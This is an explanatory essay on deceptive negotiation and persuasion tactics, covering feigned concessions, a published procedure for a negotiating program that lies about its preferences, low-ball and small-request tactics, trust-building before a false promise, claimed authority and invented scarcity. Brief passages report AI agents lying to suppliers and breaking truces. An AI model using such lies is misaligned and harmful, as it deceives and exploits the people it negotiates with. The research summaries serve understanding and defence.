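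Negotiators who used the tactic got favourable outcomes. How much they hoped to gain best predicted those outcomes, and how accurately they read the other side mattered less. Ambition may therefore explain some of the advantage, since ambitious people would have pushed hard without lying. The tactic was more common among negotiators who cared mainly about their own results, and less common when both sides had realised they wanted the same thing.

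A feigned concession also differs from a false promise in that the deceiver doesn't have to break his word afterwards. The buyer who lied about January has his profit once the contract is signed, and he can then keep every term of it. The two lies can also work together. A supplier who believes that he gave up January for her sake may feel petty if she keeps asking for a written commitment to the spring orders. If she stops asking, he avoids the one check that could have exposed the false promise. The 1997 experiment concerned trades between issues and cannot show how often this happens.

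### A lying procedure for a software negotiator

In 2016 Gratch, Nazari and Johnson of the University of Southern California worked out, in *The Misrepresentation Game*, how a computer program could use the same lie. They wanted to understand how a selfish negotiator could exploit people's sense of fairness, partly so that students could practise against such opponents. The program was much simpler than the AI agents that now lie to suppliers, because it followed a fixed rule chosen by its designers.

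In one illustration, a man and a woman divide a basket of three apples and three oranges. He values every fruit at $5. She values apples at $10 each and has no use for oranges. If both are honest and want to gain equally, he takes the oranges and one apple, and she takes the other two apples, so each gets fruit they value at $20.

If she claims to value all six fruits equally, as he does, the basket seems to be worth $30 to each of them, a fair share seems to be $15, and trading seems to gain them nothing. She then lets him have all the oranges, which looks like a real sacrifice, and takes all the apples in return.

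| Deal | Worth to him | Worth to her, going by her lie | True worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: he takes three oranges and an apple, she takes two apples | $20 | $10 | $20 |
| After the lie: he takes three oranges, she takes three apples | $15 | $15 | $30 |
| Reversed: he takes three apples, she takes three oranges | $15 | $15 | $0 |

The lie costs him $5 and gains her $10. He ends up with what he would have had if they had cut every fruit in half, so she gets all the benefit of their different tastes. But the shares look equal to him, so he has no reason to complain. Gratch and colleagues call this tactic the "fixed-pie lie". They argue that people are ready to believe it because they tend to start a negotiation assuming that the other side's wishes directly oppose their own, a habit called the fixed-pie bias.

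The general version treats the lie as a problem of choosing numbers. Let aᵢ be the deceiver's true weight for issue i, bᵢ the target's weight, and cᵢ the false weight that the deceiver announces. If the deceiver gets xᵢ of each issue and the target gets yᵢ, the deal looks fair to the target as long as

Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢyᵢ,

which means that the deceiver seems to gain no more than the target does. The deal must also look efficient, in the sense that neither could apparently do better without hurting the other. Within these limits, the deceiver looks for the false weights that make its true gain, Σ aᵢxᵢ, as large as possible. To keep the problem manageable, Gratch and colleagues assume that each side merely ranks the issues, with the least important worth 1 point, the next worth 2, and so on. When every issue comes in the same quantity, the best lie is to announce the target's own ranking, a result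 that they credit to a proof by Nguyen.

The program usually has to learn that ranking first. It asks the person to compare two things at a time, such as apples and bananas, and picks the questions that most reduce what it could lose by guessing wrong. After each answer, it claims to have the same preference. This is itself a kind of false reciprocity, because the program responds to a true answer with a false one. Finally, the program makes a single offer, which the person can accept or reject.

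Suppose a program and a person are dividing a pear, a banana and an apple. The pear is worth 3 points to the program, the banana 2 and the apple 1, while the person's values are the reverse. The program claims to like apples best too, offers the person the apple, and keeps the rest. The person gets 3 points and thinks the program also got 3, with 2 for the banana and 1 for the pear, but it actually got 5. If both had been honest, each could have taken their favourite and half the banana, for 4 points each.

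Gratch and colleagues calculated the results for all 14,400 combinations of rankings over five issues, assuming that the deceiver already knew the target's ranking. Lying never left the deceiver worse off. When the issues could be divided in any proportion, it helped in every case except where the two sides actually had identical rankings. The advantage was less reliable when the deceiver was a program that had to learn the ranking by asking a simulated, truthful opponent whose ranking was the exact opposite of its own. The fixed-pie lie did best once the program had learned the full ranking, but at some earlier points an honest program earned more.

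They then tested whether people would accept the offer. Seventy-five people recruited online read a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit, imagined that they were taking part, and received the same offer in every version. When the opponent had told the fixed-pie lie, 88% accepted. The figure was 58% when it had honestly stated its preferences and 56% when it had asked questions without revealing anything about itself. The average fairness rating on a five-point scale was 3.73 after the lie and 2.81 after the honest statement.

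The honest opponent in this test was also greedy. It revealed that the two sides had different tastes and then kept most of the benefit, which people could see and resented. An honest opponent would normally have to offer more, and the test doesn't show whether people would have accepted a fair offer from it as readily as they accepted the liar's. The groups were small, and nobody bargained with a working program. Still, trust ratings were almost the same in all three groups, between 3.04 and 3.19, so the lie made the deal look fair without making the opponent seem more honest. Such a lie might therefore do little to make a separate promise believable.

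The American Bar Association's ethics code makes much the same distinction as American courts. Gratch and colleagues note that the code forbids lawyers to knowingly misstate facts but does not count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts.

### How the tactics fail

The man with the fruit basket can expose the lie by proposing the reverse of her offer, so that he takes the apples and she takes the oranges. The reversed deal is worth nothing to her, though it would be worth $15, the same as her own offer, if she had told the truth. She has to accept a useless basket or explain why she suddenly cares so much about apples. He risks nothing by proposing it, because he likes all the fruit equally. A supplier can test a buyer in a similar way by offering delivery in January, the date he said he needed, at full price. This is riskier for her than for the man, since she prefers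 March and the buyer might accept.

Lying too early can also backfire on the deceiver. If the program states a false preference for apples and the person turns out to dislike them, it must either take apples it has no use for or reveal the lie. A company that tells different customers different stories may be exposed if they compare notes. The target may also know the deceiver's business well enough to see what he really wants, and then a feigned concession won't work.

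Favours are harder to resist in this way, because people can recognise the motive behind a favour and still feel indebted. Chan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the effects of helper intentions on gratitude and indebtedness*, asked 759 American students to recall a favour from either a kind or a selfish helper, and to imagine receiving help from someone with kind, selfish or unclear motives. Selfish motives made them much less grateful, but had almost no effect on how indebted they felt. The helper's motive did affect how inclined they were to return the favour, so people who feel equally indebted may not be equally likely to reciprocate. The decision makers in Munich also knew what the gifts were for, and most of them still favoured the giver.

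People react more sharply to concessions that they recognise as a ploy. In an experiment by Ricky Wong and colleagues, which Harvard's Program on Negotiation describes, 180 students bargained in pairs over the price of a display screen. Some buyers were told to ask for the lowest possible price and, if the seller refused, to move at once to a more moderate one. The same pairs then negotiated over a microchip. Sellers who had spotted the tactic opened this second negotiation with tougher demands and got better results than sellers who had not. They also trusted their counterpart less and were more likely to choose someone else for a joint project. Sellers who spot the tactic may also be better negotiators, which would explain some of the difference in results. The sellers could retaliate only because there was a second negotiation, and a buyer who never means to place his spring orders has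 little reason to come back for one.

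## How consistency is exploited through small agreements and kept promises

A buyer who expects to deal with the same supplier several times can prepare her to accept a false promise in two ways. He can get her to agree to something small, so that refusing him later feels like going back on her word. He can also keep a few small promises so that she believes a large one. Cialdini's consistency principle covers only the first tactic, which relies on her wish to act in line with what she has already said and done. The second relies on the usually sensible habit of judging people by their record.

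### Small first requests

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later they asked to send five or six men into their homes for two hours to list every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who heard only the large request.

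In their second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked people to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. With no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a tiny road-safety sign two weeks before. Even signing a petition to keep California beautiful raised the figure to nearly half, although the large request concerned a different subject and came from a different person, to whom they owed nothing. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favour begin to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things.

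Later research found a much weaker effect. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), put the correlation between hearing the small request and agreeing to the large one at 0.17 under the best conditions. If half of all people agree overall, that corresponds to agreement rising from 41.5% to 58.5%. The technique worked only when the request served a good cause, and a discount for a corporate buyer does not serve one. The meta-analysis also found no sign that more demanding first requests worked better, although the self-image explanation predicts that they should.

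Timing is another difficulty for a negotiator. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) followed a small request with a large one, either immediately or two days later, from either the same person or someone new. Compliance with the large request rose in three of the four combinations, but when the same person asked again immediately, people agreed less often than those who had heard only the large request. A buyer who seeks a series of small agreements in a single meeting is in the same position, so he may do better to spread his requests over several weeks.

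### The low-ball

Isenberg and Brauer (2022) group the small first request with the low-ball because both begin with an easy step that makes a harder one more likely. But in a low-ball, the request stays the same and its terms get worse after the person agrees. Cialdini and colleagues (1978) asked students to take part in a study. Some learned that it started at seven in the morning only after they had agreed, and 53% of them turned up, compared with 24% of those who knew the time from the start.

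Car dealers use a commercial version of this tactic. A salesperson agrees on a price with a customer, then claims to discover that the dealership would lose money on it and asks for $500 more. The opening price is a false assurance, but unlike most false assurances, it is withdrawn before the customer makes her final decision. She knows the real terms and can still walk away, so if she goes ahead, it is not because she has a false belief about the price.

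The threshold model shows how this can happen. Suppose the supplier puts the chance of receiving the promised orders at 0.65, above her threshold of 0.60, so she agrees. The buyer then announces a budget cut he has known about all along, and the smaller orders would earn her $5,000 instead of $6,000. Accepting is now worth 0.65 × 5,000 − 0.35 × 4,000 = $1,850, less than the $2,000 she can get from her other customer. But if she would give up more than $150 to avoid the embarrassment of going back on her word, she still accepts. If the buyer had cut her gain to $3,000, the deal would have been worth only $550, and she would have accepted only if she were willing to give up more than $1,450.

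The evidence for the low-ball is stronger than for the small first request. *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 comparisons, most from outside the laboratory. Of the people who heard the better terms first, 53.7% accepted the worse ones, compared with 32.6% of those who heard only the worse terms. These totals are a little crude, because Burger and Caputo added up the participants in each condition. They also included only published studies, and researchers publish failures less often.

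The size of the increase mattered. In a study by Wang, Brownstein and Katzev, 26% of people gave $2 to a cancer charity when asked for it directly. Others agreed to a smaller sum and were then asked for the rest. When the first sum was $1.50, 41% gave the full $2, compared with 19% when it was $1 and 11% when it was 50 cents. Burger and Caputo found five comparisons in which the final cost was at least 50% higher than the first. In these, the low-ball produced slightly less agreement than an honest request, though the difference could be due to chance. They suggest that a big jump looks like a trick or seems unreasonable beside the original figure. A buyer using this tactic therefore has to keep the change in terms small.

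People may keep to the deal because they feel committed to the action itself, feel that they owe something to the person they said yes to, or worry about looking insincere. In two studies by Burger and Petty, the effect shrank or disappeared when a different person announced the higher cost, which suggests that loyalty to the first person matters. If so, the tactic should work better when a buyer who blames head office delivers the bad news himself. Burger and Cornelius interrupted some people before they could say yes aloud, and these people were less likely to accept the worse terms. A supplier may therefore find it easier to refuse if she doesn't agree aloud until she has seen every term.

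None of this requires the supplier to trust the buyer more, though she might if agreeing changed her beliefs. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable when their actions clash with their beliefs, and they may change their beliefs to relieve the discomfort. A supplier who had agreed against her better judgement might then persuade herself that the buyer was honest.

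In a classic test of cognitive dissonance theory, people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that those who feel free to refuse will change their minds more than those who do not. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) found no such difference, though both groups changed their opinions more than people who wrote a neutral essay. In *When Replication Fails*, the replicators, Sleegers et al. (2024), caution that they tested only one method and could not refute the theory. In any case, Cialdini and colleagues had already rejected dissonance as an explanation of the low-ball in 1978.

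### Sobel's theory of credibility

A deceiver can also make himself look consistent. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) examines how someone with unknown motives earns trust and when he benefits from abusing it.

In the model, a receiver relies on a sender over a limited number of rounds. The sender is either a friend, who wants what the receiver wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver does not know which, but starts with an estimate of the odds. Each round, both first learn how much is at stake. Then only the sender learns the relevant facts and reports them, truthfully or not. The receiver acts, then finds out whether the report was true.

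A friend tells the truth. An enemy gains immediately from a lie, and gains more when the stakes are high and when the receiver trusts him. But the lie also exposes him, and the receiver ignores him from then on. He therefore tells the truth while little is at stake and lies once the gain exceeds what his reputation could bring him in the remaining rounds. In the last round he lies because his reputation has no further use.

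When the stakes are so low that friends and enemies both tell the truth, the receiver learns nothing from a true report about which one she is dealing with. She learns only in rounds where an enemy might have lied. In some of these rounds, an enemy has to be unpredictable. If she were sure that an enemy would lie, a true report would convince her that he was a friend, so he would be tempted to tell the truth. If she were sure he would tell the truth, she would rely on him fully, so he would be tempted to lie. He therefore lies some of the time, and each true report raises her trust a little.

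The argument applies to useful services as well as information, so it covers a buyer who pays on time and keeps appointments. Suppose that breaking a small promise would save him $200 but end the relationship, while a later false promise would win him a $4,000 discount. He should keep the small promise if he thinks he has at least a 5% chance of getting the discount. Someone running a Ponzi scheme makes a similar calculation when he pays early investors on time. AI agents have also agreed to truces and later broken them.

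### How much a kept promise proves

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far such a record should move the supplier. Imagine 100 business partners, half of them honest. The honest ones keep every small promise, and the deceivers keep each one with probability 0.8. After three promises, all 50 honest partners have a perfect record, but so do about 26 of the deceivers (50 × 0.8³). The chance that a partner with a perfect record is honest is therefore

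0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8³) = 0.66.

After five kept promises, the chance that the partner is honest is 0.75. If honest partners also keep large promises and deceivers break them, the supplier can compare this chance directly with her threshold of 0.60. She would accept after only two kept promises, which bring the chance to 0.61.

If deceivers always keep small promises, as Sobel's enemy does when little is at stake, all 100 partners have a perfect record after five promises, or fifty. The chance that any one of them is honest is still 0.50, because the kept promises don't distinguish honest partners from deceivers. The supplier who assumes that deceivers keep each small promise with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 1, overestimates her partner's honesty and accepts a bad deal.

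A kept promise is stronger evidence of honesty when breaking it would have been more tempting. If a promise is so tempting to break that only one deceiver in five would keep it, keeping it once raises the chance of honesty from 0.50 to 0.83, which is more than five small promises did. A supplier can therefore learn more from deposits and penalties than from a partner's long record of arriving on time for lunch. Honest people also break some promises by mistake, which weakens the evidence further. If honest partners keep 95% of their small promises, three kept in a row raise the chance of honesty only to 0.63.

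### Why people keep promises they could break

The cheap-talk analysis predicts that a promise with no penalty behind it should change nothing. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, tested this with students in California, using a game that resembles the supplier's problem. The first player can stay out, which gives each player $5, or go in and rely on the second. The second player can then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and roll a die. If he rolls, the first player has a five-in-six chance of getting $12 and otherwise gets nothing, which averages $10.

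The second player has an excuse, like a buyer whose orders never arrive, because a first player who ends up with nothing cannot tell whether he betrayed her or the roll went badly. She can expect to earn more by going in than by staying out if she thinks the chance that he will roll is above 0.50. In another version of the game, staying out paid $7, which raised the threshold to 0.70.

In some sessions the second player could first send a written message. Many promised to roll, and promises greatly increased cooperation. Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting people down. Suppose he believes that she puts the chance of his rolling at q. By keeping the $14, he would disappoint her by 10q dollars. If each dollar of disappointment costs him g in guilt, he rolls when

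14 − 10gq < 10, or gq > 0.4.

Someone with g = 0.5 would roll only if he thought she was more than 80% sure he would. A promise is harder for him to break because he knows it raises her confidence.

Players might also have kept their word because the researchers could see what they did. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind repeat of the experiment designed to remove that concern, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

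Guilt over disappointing others only partly explains why people keep promises. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, had 192 German students chat in pairs before a computer decided which of them would choose between the two options. In half of the pairs, the chooser then got a new partner, whose earlier conversation he could read. The new partner did not know about the switch, so if her first partner had promised her a roll, she expected one just as confidently. If people kept promises only to avoid disappointing others, the switch should have made no difference.

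Choosers who had made a promise rolled 73% of the time when they faced the person they had made it to. When they faced someone who had received the same promise from another student, they rolled 54% of the time, about as often as choosers who had promised nothing. Their beliefs about what the partner expected barely differed in the two cases. People seem to feel bound by their own word, and much less by someone else's. A supplier therefore has reason to ask who will place the spring orders. If the buyer changes jobs in the winter, his successor may feel no obligation to her even though he knows she is counting on the orders.

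### Whether believing promises is a mistake

These results are evidence against treating targets as gullible, since it can be right to believe promises this reliable even though doing so sometimes loses money. Most promises in Vanberg's experiment were kept, although the chooser would have earned four euros more by breaking one anonymously. If promises in the Californian game were equally reliable, going in would have been worth $7.30 on average, compared with $5 for staying out, or $7 in the harder version. A supplier with a 73% chance of receiving her orders should also accept, since the deal would be worth $3,300 to her and her other customer only $2,000.

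The objection has some merit, and it fits Levine's view that trust is a sensible default. But the 73% comes from students who had a few euros at stake and had not sought out anyone to deceive. A buyer may have $4,000 to gain and may have picked this supplier because she seemed trusting. On the other hand, many buyers have a reputation to protect, while Vanberg's students never met the same partner twice. The laboratory figure could therefore be too high or too low for any particular deal. A larger possible loss would also raise the supplier's threshold. If the discount put $12,000 of her money at risk instead of $4,000, the threshold would rise to 0.78, and a 73% chance that the buyer would keep the promise would no longer be enough.

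### Trust after a broken promise

Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, studied how trust recovers after a betrayal. In each of seven rounds, 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to send back. The partner was fictitious, and the researchers had set the returns in advance at nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five.

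Half of the participants also received a false promise before each of the first two rounds, saying that the partner would return $12. The second promise worked even though the partner had just broken the first. The researchers estimated that people who received it were 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money in that round than people who had suffered the same loss without a promise.

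The lies did more lasting damage to trust than the losses did. Among people who received no further messages, those who had heard false promises were 36 percentage points less likely than the others to pass their money in the sixth round, after three fair returns. Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers, but they projected this from a curve fitted to a few rounds. Even so, people were more forgiving than the receiver in Sobel's model, who stops listening after one lie.

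Before the third round, the partner made some participants a new promise to always return $9. This raised the share who passed their money by 58 percentage points among people he had not lied to, but by only about 7 among those he had. By the sixth round the promise made little difference to either group, because fair returns had already restored most of the trust. An apology alone had no significant effect, but it included no explanation or offer to repay the money.

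Schweitzer and colleagues also calculated what a real partner would have earned by behaving this way. In the first two rounds, a liar would have made $12.10 a round, compared with $8.53 for someone who kept all the money without promising anything. Over the next four rounds, the liar would have made $3.95 a round, compared with $6.48 for the person who made no promises. The lies would have gained him about $7 by the end of the second round and then lost him about $2.50 a round, so he would have had to stay for three more rounds before they cost him money overall.

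The experiment probably makes recovery look easier than it is in business. Participants learned what their partner would have returned even in rounds when they kept their $6, so they could watch the partner become reliable without risking anything. A supplier who stops dealing with a buyer after the spring orders fail to arrive doesn't see how the buyer behaves later, and has to risk more money to find out whether the buyer has changed.

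## How claimed authority takes the place of checking

A buyer can claim authority in a single sentence, whereas a record of kept promises takes months to build. He might claim expertise ("our analysts have forecast demand for 5,000 units"), backing ("the board has approved the orders") or limits on what he can agree to ("I'm not allowed to pay more"). Any of these claims can lead a supplier to stop asking questions, because somebody who knows more or ranks higher than the buyer seems to have the answers.

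Expertise and backing raise her belief in the promise (p). A claimed limit on what the buyer can pay does not change p, but it makes refusing look less worthwhile. Suppose she thinks holding out has an even chance of bringing a better offer, worth $3,000 to her, and that she will otherwise sell to her other customer for $2,000. Refusing is then worth $2,500, and her threshold is 0.65. If she believes the buyer cannot pay more, refusing is worth only $2,000 and the threshold falls to 0.60.

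### What the target would have to check

To test a claim of expertise, the supplier would have to find out whether the analysts know this market and whether they concluded what the buyer says they did. Even if she had their report, she might not be able to judge it. Rhoads and Cialdini describe an experiment by Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) in which mock jurors heard a scientist testify that a chemical causes cancer. Impressive credentials made him more persuasive only when he used language the jurors could barely follow. When he spoke plainly, they could weigh the evidence themselves. A deceiver with a weak forecast therefore has a reason to make it complicated.

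Experts persuade less when they seem biased, and a buyer's own analysts have an obvious bias. The buyer can reduce this problem by admitting a small weakness. In another study that Rhoads and Cialdini cite, jurors thought a lawyer was more honest and favoured his side more in their verdicts when he was the first to mention a flaw in his own case. A buyer could concede that his autumn forecast is shaky. He loses nothing by this if he doesn't plan to order in the spring either.

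Genuine board approval would be valuable because it could still count after the buyer had left. But the supplier would need to know what the board approved, because the claim may be a palter if the directors only agreed on a general purchasing budget. She could ask for the minutes, which the company may have good reasons to keep private, or call the buyer's superior, which the buyer may take as an insult.

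A claimed limit is harder still to check, because it depends on the buyer's private instructions, and his employer, who also wants a low price, would probably confirm whatever he said. Many spending limits are real, but a company can also invent limits for its staff to quote. Rhoads and Cialdini describe a vacuum cleaner company that taught trainees to tell customers that company policy forbade a second visit. A car salesperson using the low-ball can likewise stay on friendly terms with the customer by blaming the higher price on an unseen sales manager, whom the customer can't argue with.

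These examples come from sales practice, so they don't show how often customers believe such claims. They do suggest that a negotiator can test a claimed limit by asking whether it makes sense for the company that supposedly set it. A company that wants to sell vacuum cleaners, for example, would gladly send someone back. If a buyer says he isn't allowed to sign an order until the discount has taken effect, the supplier can ask why any company would want such a rule.

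### Milgram and his critics

The best-known research on authority concerns orders. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, asked volunteers to give another man an electric shock for each mistake in a memory test, raising the voltage each time. The man was an actor, and the shocks were fake. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the maximum of 450 volts. Obedience depended heavily on who gave the instruction. In a later variation, the scientist told volunteers to stop while the victim insisted that they continue, and nobody gave another shock.

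Stricter ethical standards now make it difficult to repeat Milgram's experiment in full. Jerry Burger stopped his version at 150 volts, when the victim first protests aloud, because 79% of Milgram's volunteers who passed that point had continued to the maximum voltage. In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), he reported that his 70 participants were only slightly less obedient than Milgram's. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025), Grzyb and Dolinski found that 36 of 40 participants in the standard role went to 150 volts.

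Researchers disagree about what Milgram's volunteers believed. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020) reanalysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of 23 variations, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave milder shocks on average than those with doubts. According to Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims*, the data came from 656 questionnaires, 56% of the volunteers refused to continue at some point, and believers were two and a half times as likely to refuse. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes a study of 91 recorded interviews in which 72% of the obedient volunteers said the man they were told to shock had not really been harmed.

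Some of these answers may be excuses, since people who have just gone to 450 volts have a reason to say they never took the shocks seriously. Niemi, Machery and Doris defend Milgram in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They point out that most volunteers said they had believed the set-up, and that obedient and defiant volunteers reported similar levels of belief. They also count 20 replications, some loose. Part of the disagreement may come from how each side treats volunteers who were fairly sure, but not certain, that the shocks were real.

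Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that Kaposi and Sumeghy studied recordings of 136 sessions. The obedient volunteers skipped or spoiled part of the memory test in 48% of their shock sequences, often by reading out the next question over the victim's screams. The figure for volunteers who eventually refused was 31%, up to the point where they stopped. The obedient volunteers do not seem to have been persuaded of the experiment's scientific value, though their motives cannot be determined from the tapes. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) adds a historian's account that Milgram refined his procedure to produce high obedience, so his 65% obedience rate is a poor guide to how often people obey in ordinary life.

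Milgram measured obedience and did not test whether authority makes people believe a promise. But if a volunteer asked about lasting harm, the experimenter gave a scripted assurance that the shocks caused no permanent tissue damage. Some volunteers may have continued because they trusted a Yale scientist not to let anyone get hurt. If so, his authority made a factual claim believable, which is closer to what a deceiver needs than obedience is.

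### The doctor on the telephone

Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes how Charles Hofling and colleagues tested this in a real hospital. A stranger calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes. The label gave 10 milligrams as the daily maximum, and hospital rules forbade telephone orders for medication. All but one of the nurses set out to give the drug, which was actually a harmless pill, before an observer stopped them. Only one questioned who he was. When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses and student nurses, 31 said they would refuse.

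Like the buyer, Dr Smith wanted something at once and promised the paperwork later. But Hofling made no comparison call without that promise, so the study measures obedience and cannot show whether the nurses relied on the promise. In interviews, about half of those who had obeyed said they hadn't noticed the overdose, and the rest had assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. They also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if a nurse refused. Refusing therefore carried a risk for the nurses that it seldom carries for a supplier, whose buyer has no rank over her.

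Rank and Jacobson (1977) later found much less obedience when they telephoned 18 nurses. This time the caller used the name of a real doctor the nurses knew, the drug was the familiar sedative Valium, and the nurses could consult colleagues. Only two nurses prepared to give the overdose. Because the researchers changed three things at once, nobody can say which mattered most. In a simulation by Delaloye and colleagues (2020), 24 of 48 pediatric emergency teams followed a senior doctor's incorrect drug order.

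The nurses in the 1977 study could recognise a dangerous dose of Valium without relying on a doctor's word. A supplier who knows roughly how many units the buyer's market can absorb has a similar advantage. Seeing others refuse may also help people resist authority. In one of Milgram's variations, the large majority of volunteers resisted after two others had refused.

### Losses to impersonation

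Impersonation fraud is closer to a false assurance in a deal, because many of its targets lose money by believing someone. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to impostors in 2025. Criminals posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion of this, up from $866 million in 2024. Those posing as government agencies took about $920 million, up from $789 million.

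Some of the costliest schemes start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name. The criminal persuades the target to move her money to "protect" it, and she can often lose all of it. The bank's name is much of the reason she believes the money will be safe.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $797.9 million in losses to government impersonation in 2025. According to MeriTalk (2026), losses were $406 million the year before, and complaints rose from 17,367 to 32,424. Most of the increase in losses came from the additional complaints, since the average loss per complaint rose only from about $23,400 to $24,600. IC3 attributes $3 billion in losses to business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send them money. Such forged instructions can also mislead AI agents. The FBI and FTC totals may include some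 of the same cases, so adding them together could count some losses twice.

Complaint figures don't measure how much of the damage is due to authority. Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) attributes the success of government impostor scams to urgency as well. Reports of these scams rose by 40% in 2025, partly because of text messages about unpaid road tolls (FTC consumer advice, 2026). The messages threaten drivers with late fees or a suspended vehicle registration unless they pay at once, so a driver might pay out of fear while still doubting that the message is real. The totals also leave out everyone who ignored the messages, so they give no success rate. The toll scam also differs from a negotiation because the driver can only pay or refuse, while a supplier can make her discount depend on proof.

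### When authority deserves trust

Deferring to authority is sound when the signs of it are hard to fake, but many are easy to fake. In a 1955 experiment that Rhoads and Cialdini describe, three and a half times as many pedestrians followed a jaywalker into traffic when he wore a business suit as when he wore work clothes.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the difficulty of faking matters. Let a be the chance that the buyer has the power to place the orders, and w the chance that he will place them if he has it, so that p = aw. With a = 0.6 and w = 0.75, p is 0.45, below the supplier's threshold of 0.60. She asks for written approval from his finance director. Every buyer with the power to order can provide it, and a fraction f of the others can forge it. Once she has seen the document, the chance that he has the power is

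0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4f).

Anyone can say the board has approved, so for a spoken claim f is 1 and her estimate stays at 0.60. If only one pretender in ten could forge the document, her estimate rises to 0.94 and p to 0.70, so she should accept. If half of them could, p reaches only 0.56 and she should still refuse.

However, proof of authority does not raise w. If she had started with a = 0.9 and w = 0.5, p would also have been 0.45, but complete proof of his authority would have raised it only to 0.50. A genuine purchasing director can lie about his plans, and his real title may make the lie more convincing.

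A claim that is easy to make can still deserve trust if a lie would be easy to expose. A buyer who names his finance director and invites the supplier to call takes a bigger risk than one who only mentions the board, and a false claim may also make him legally liable. But the supplier has to find the director's number herself for the call to be a reliable check. The FTC advises people who receive messages about tolls to contact the toll agency through a phone number or website they know is real, because the contact details in the message may lead back to the sender.

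A credential can also become easier to fake. A familiar voice used to be fairly good evidence of who was calling. In its report for 2025, the FBI described impostors who posed as senior American officials in AI-generated voice messages. A supplier who thinks she recognises the finance director's voice now has less reason to rely on it.

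## How scarcity is invented through false deadlines and rival offers

A buyer who plans to break his promise can try to deny a supplier the time she needs to find a finance director's number and call it. He might say he needs her answer by five o'clock, or that another supplier is ready to sign in her place. Neither claim of scarcity is evidence that he will place the spring orders.

In the threshold model, an invented rival makes the supplier's outside option (A) seem worse to her. Normally, she can refuse today and return to the buyer next week with more facts or a better price. If she thinks a rival will have the business by then, refusing seems less worthwhile and her threshold falls. A "last chance" offer has the same effect without a rival.

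A deadline also removes the time for checking. With the earlier figures, no deadline makes accepting sensible while the supplier has her other customer. But suppose the buyer has convinced her that the customer has gone. Accepting at once is then worth $500 to her, and waiting a day to check his promise is worth $2,700 if the offer is still open. Let d be the probability that the deadline is real. She should accept at once only if

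(1 − d) × 2,700 < 500,

which means that d must be above 0.81. The buyer therefore needs her to believe both lies, and to be fairly sure of the one about the deadline.

Scarcity can also make the deal itself look more valuable. If the supplier came to value the promised orders at $8,000 instead of $6,000, her threshold would fall from 0.60 to 0.50, even if her other customer were still available.

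### Scarce cookies and scarce products

The classic evidence that scarcity makes things more desirable is an experiment with chocolate chip cookies. In *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975) asked 146 students to taste a cookie from a jar and rate how much they would like to eat more, from 1 (very much) to 9 (not at all). The average was 5.6 when the jar held ten cookies and 4.2 when it held two. For some students, a second experimenter came in and swapped their jar of ten for a jar of two. The average was 3.5 when he said he had taken the wrong jar by accident, and 2.6 when he said his own participants had eaten more than he expected.

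Students in this last group also thought the cookies should cost about 66 cents a pound, compared with 46 cents among those who had ten throughout, but they did not think the cookies tasted any better. The results suggest that a buyer who says rival sellers are taking his business will do better than one who only says it is limited, although the students did not have to pay or give up anything.

The effect also seems to depend on people not noticing the tactic. Worchel and colleagues ran a second study with 66 students, 13 of whom guessed its purpose. Those 13 rated the cookies highest when they had become plentiful and lowest when they had become scarce, though the group was too small to rule out chance. When the researchers included them in the analysis, scarcity had no effect.

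Later studies of shopping point to a modest average effect of scarcity. *Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 416 results from 131 studies and found that signs of scarcity raised people's intention to buy by 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw such a sign would be keener to buy than one who did not about 59% of the time. The effect on how much people were willing to pay was larger, at 0.47 standard deviations.

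The average includes cases in which scarcity had almost no effect. For practical products, time limits had an effect of 0.02 and limited supply −0.02, and only shortages caused by other customers' demand made people keener to buy (0.41). For purchases that people considered important, time limits had an effect of 0.63 and high demand 0.08. A supply contract is both practical and important, so it is unclear which figures apply to it. The two estimates for time limits are also based on fewer than ten results each, and 178 of the 193 results on buying intentions came from hypothetical situations.

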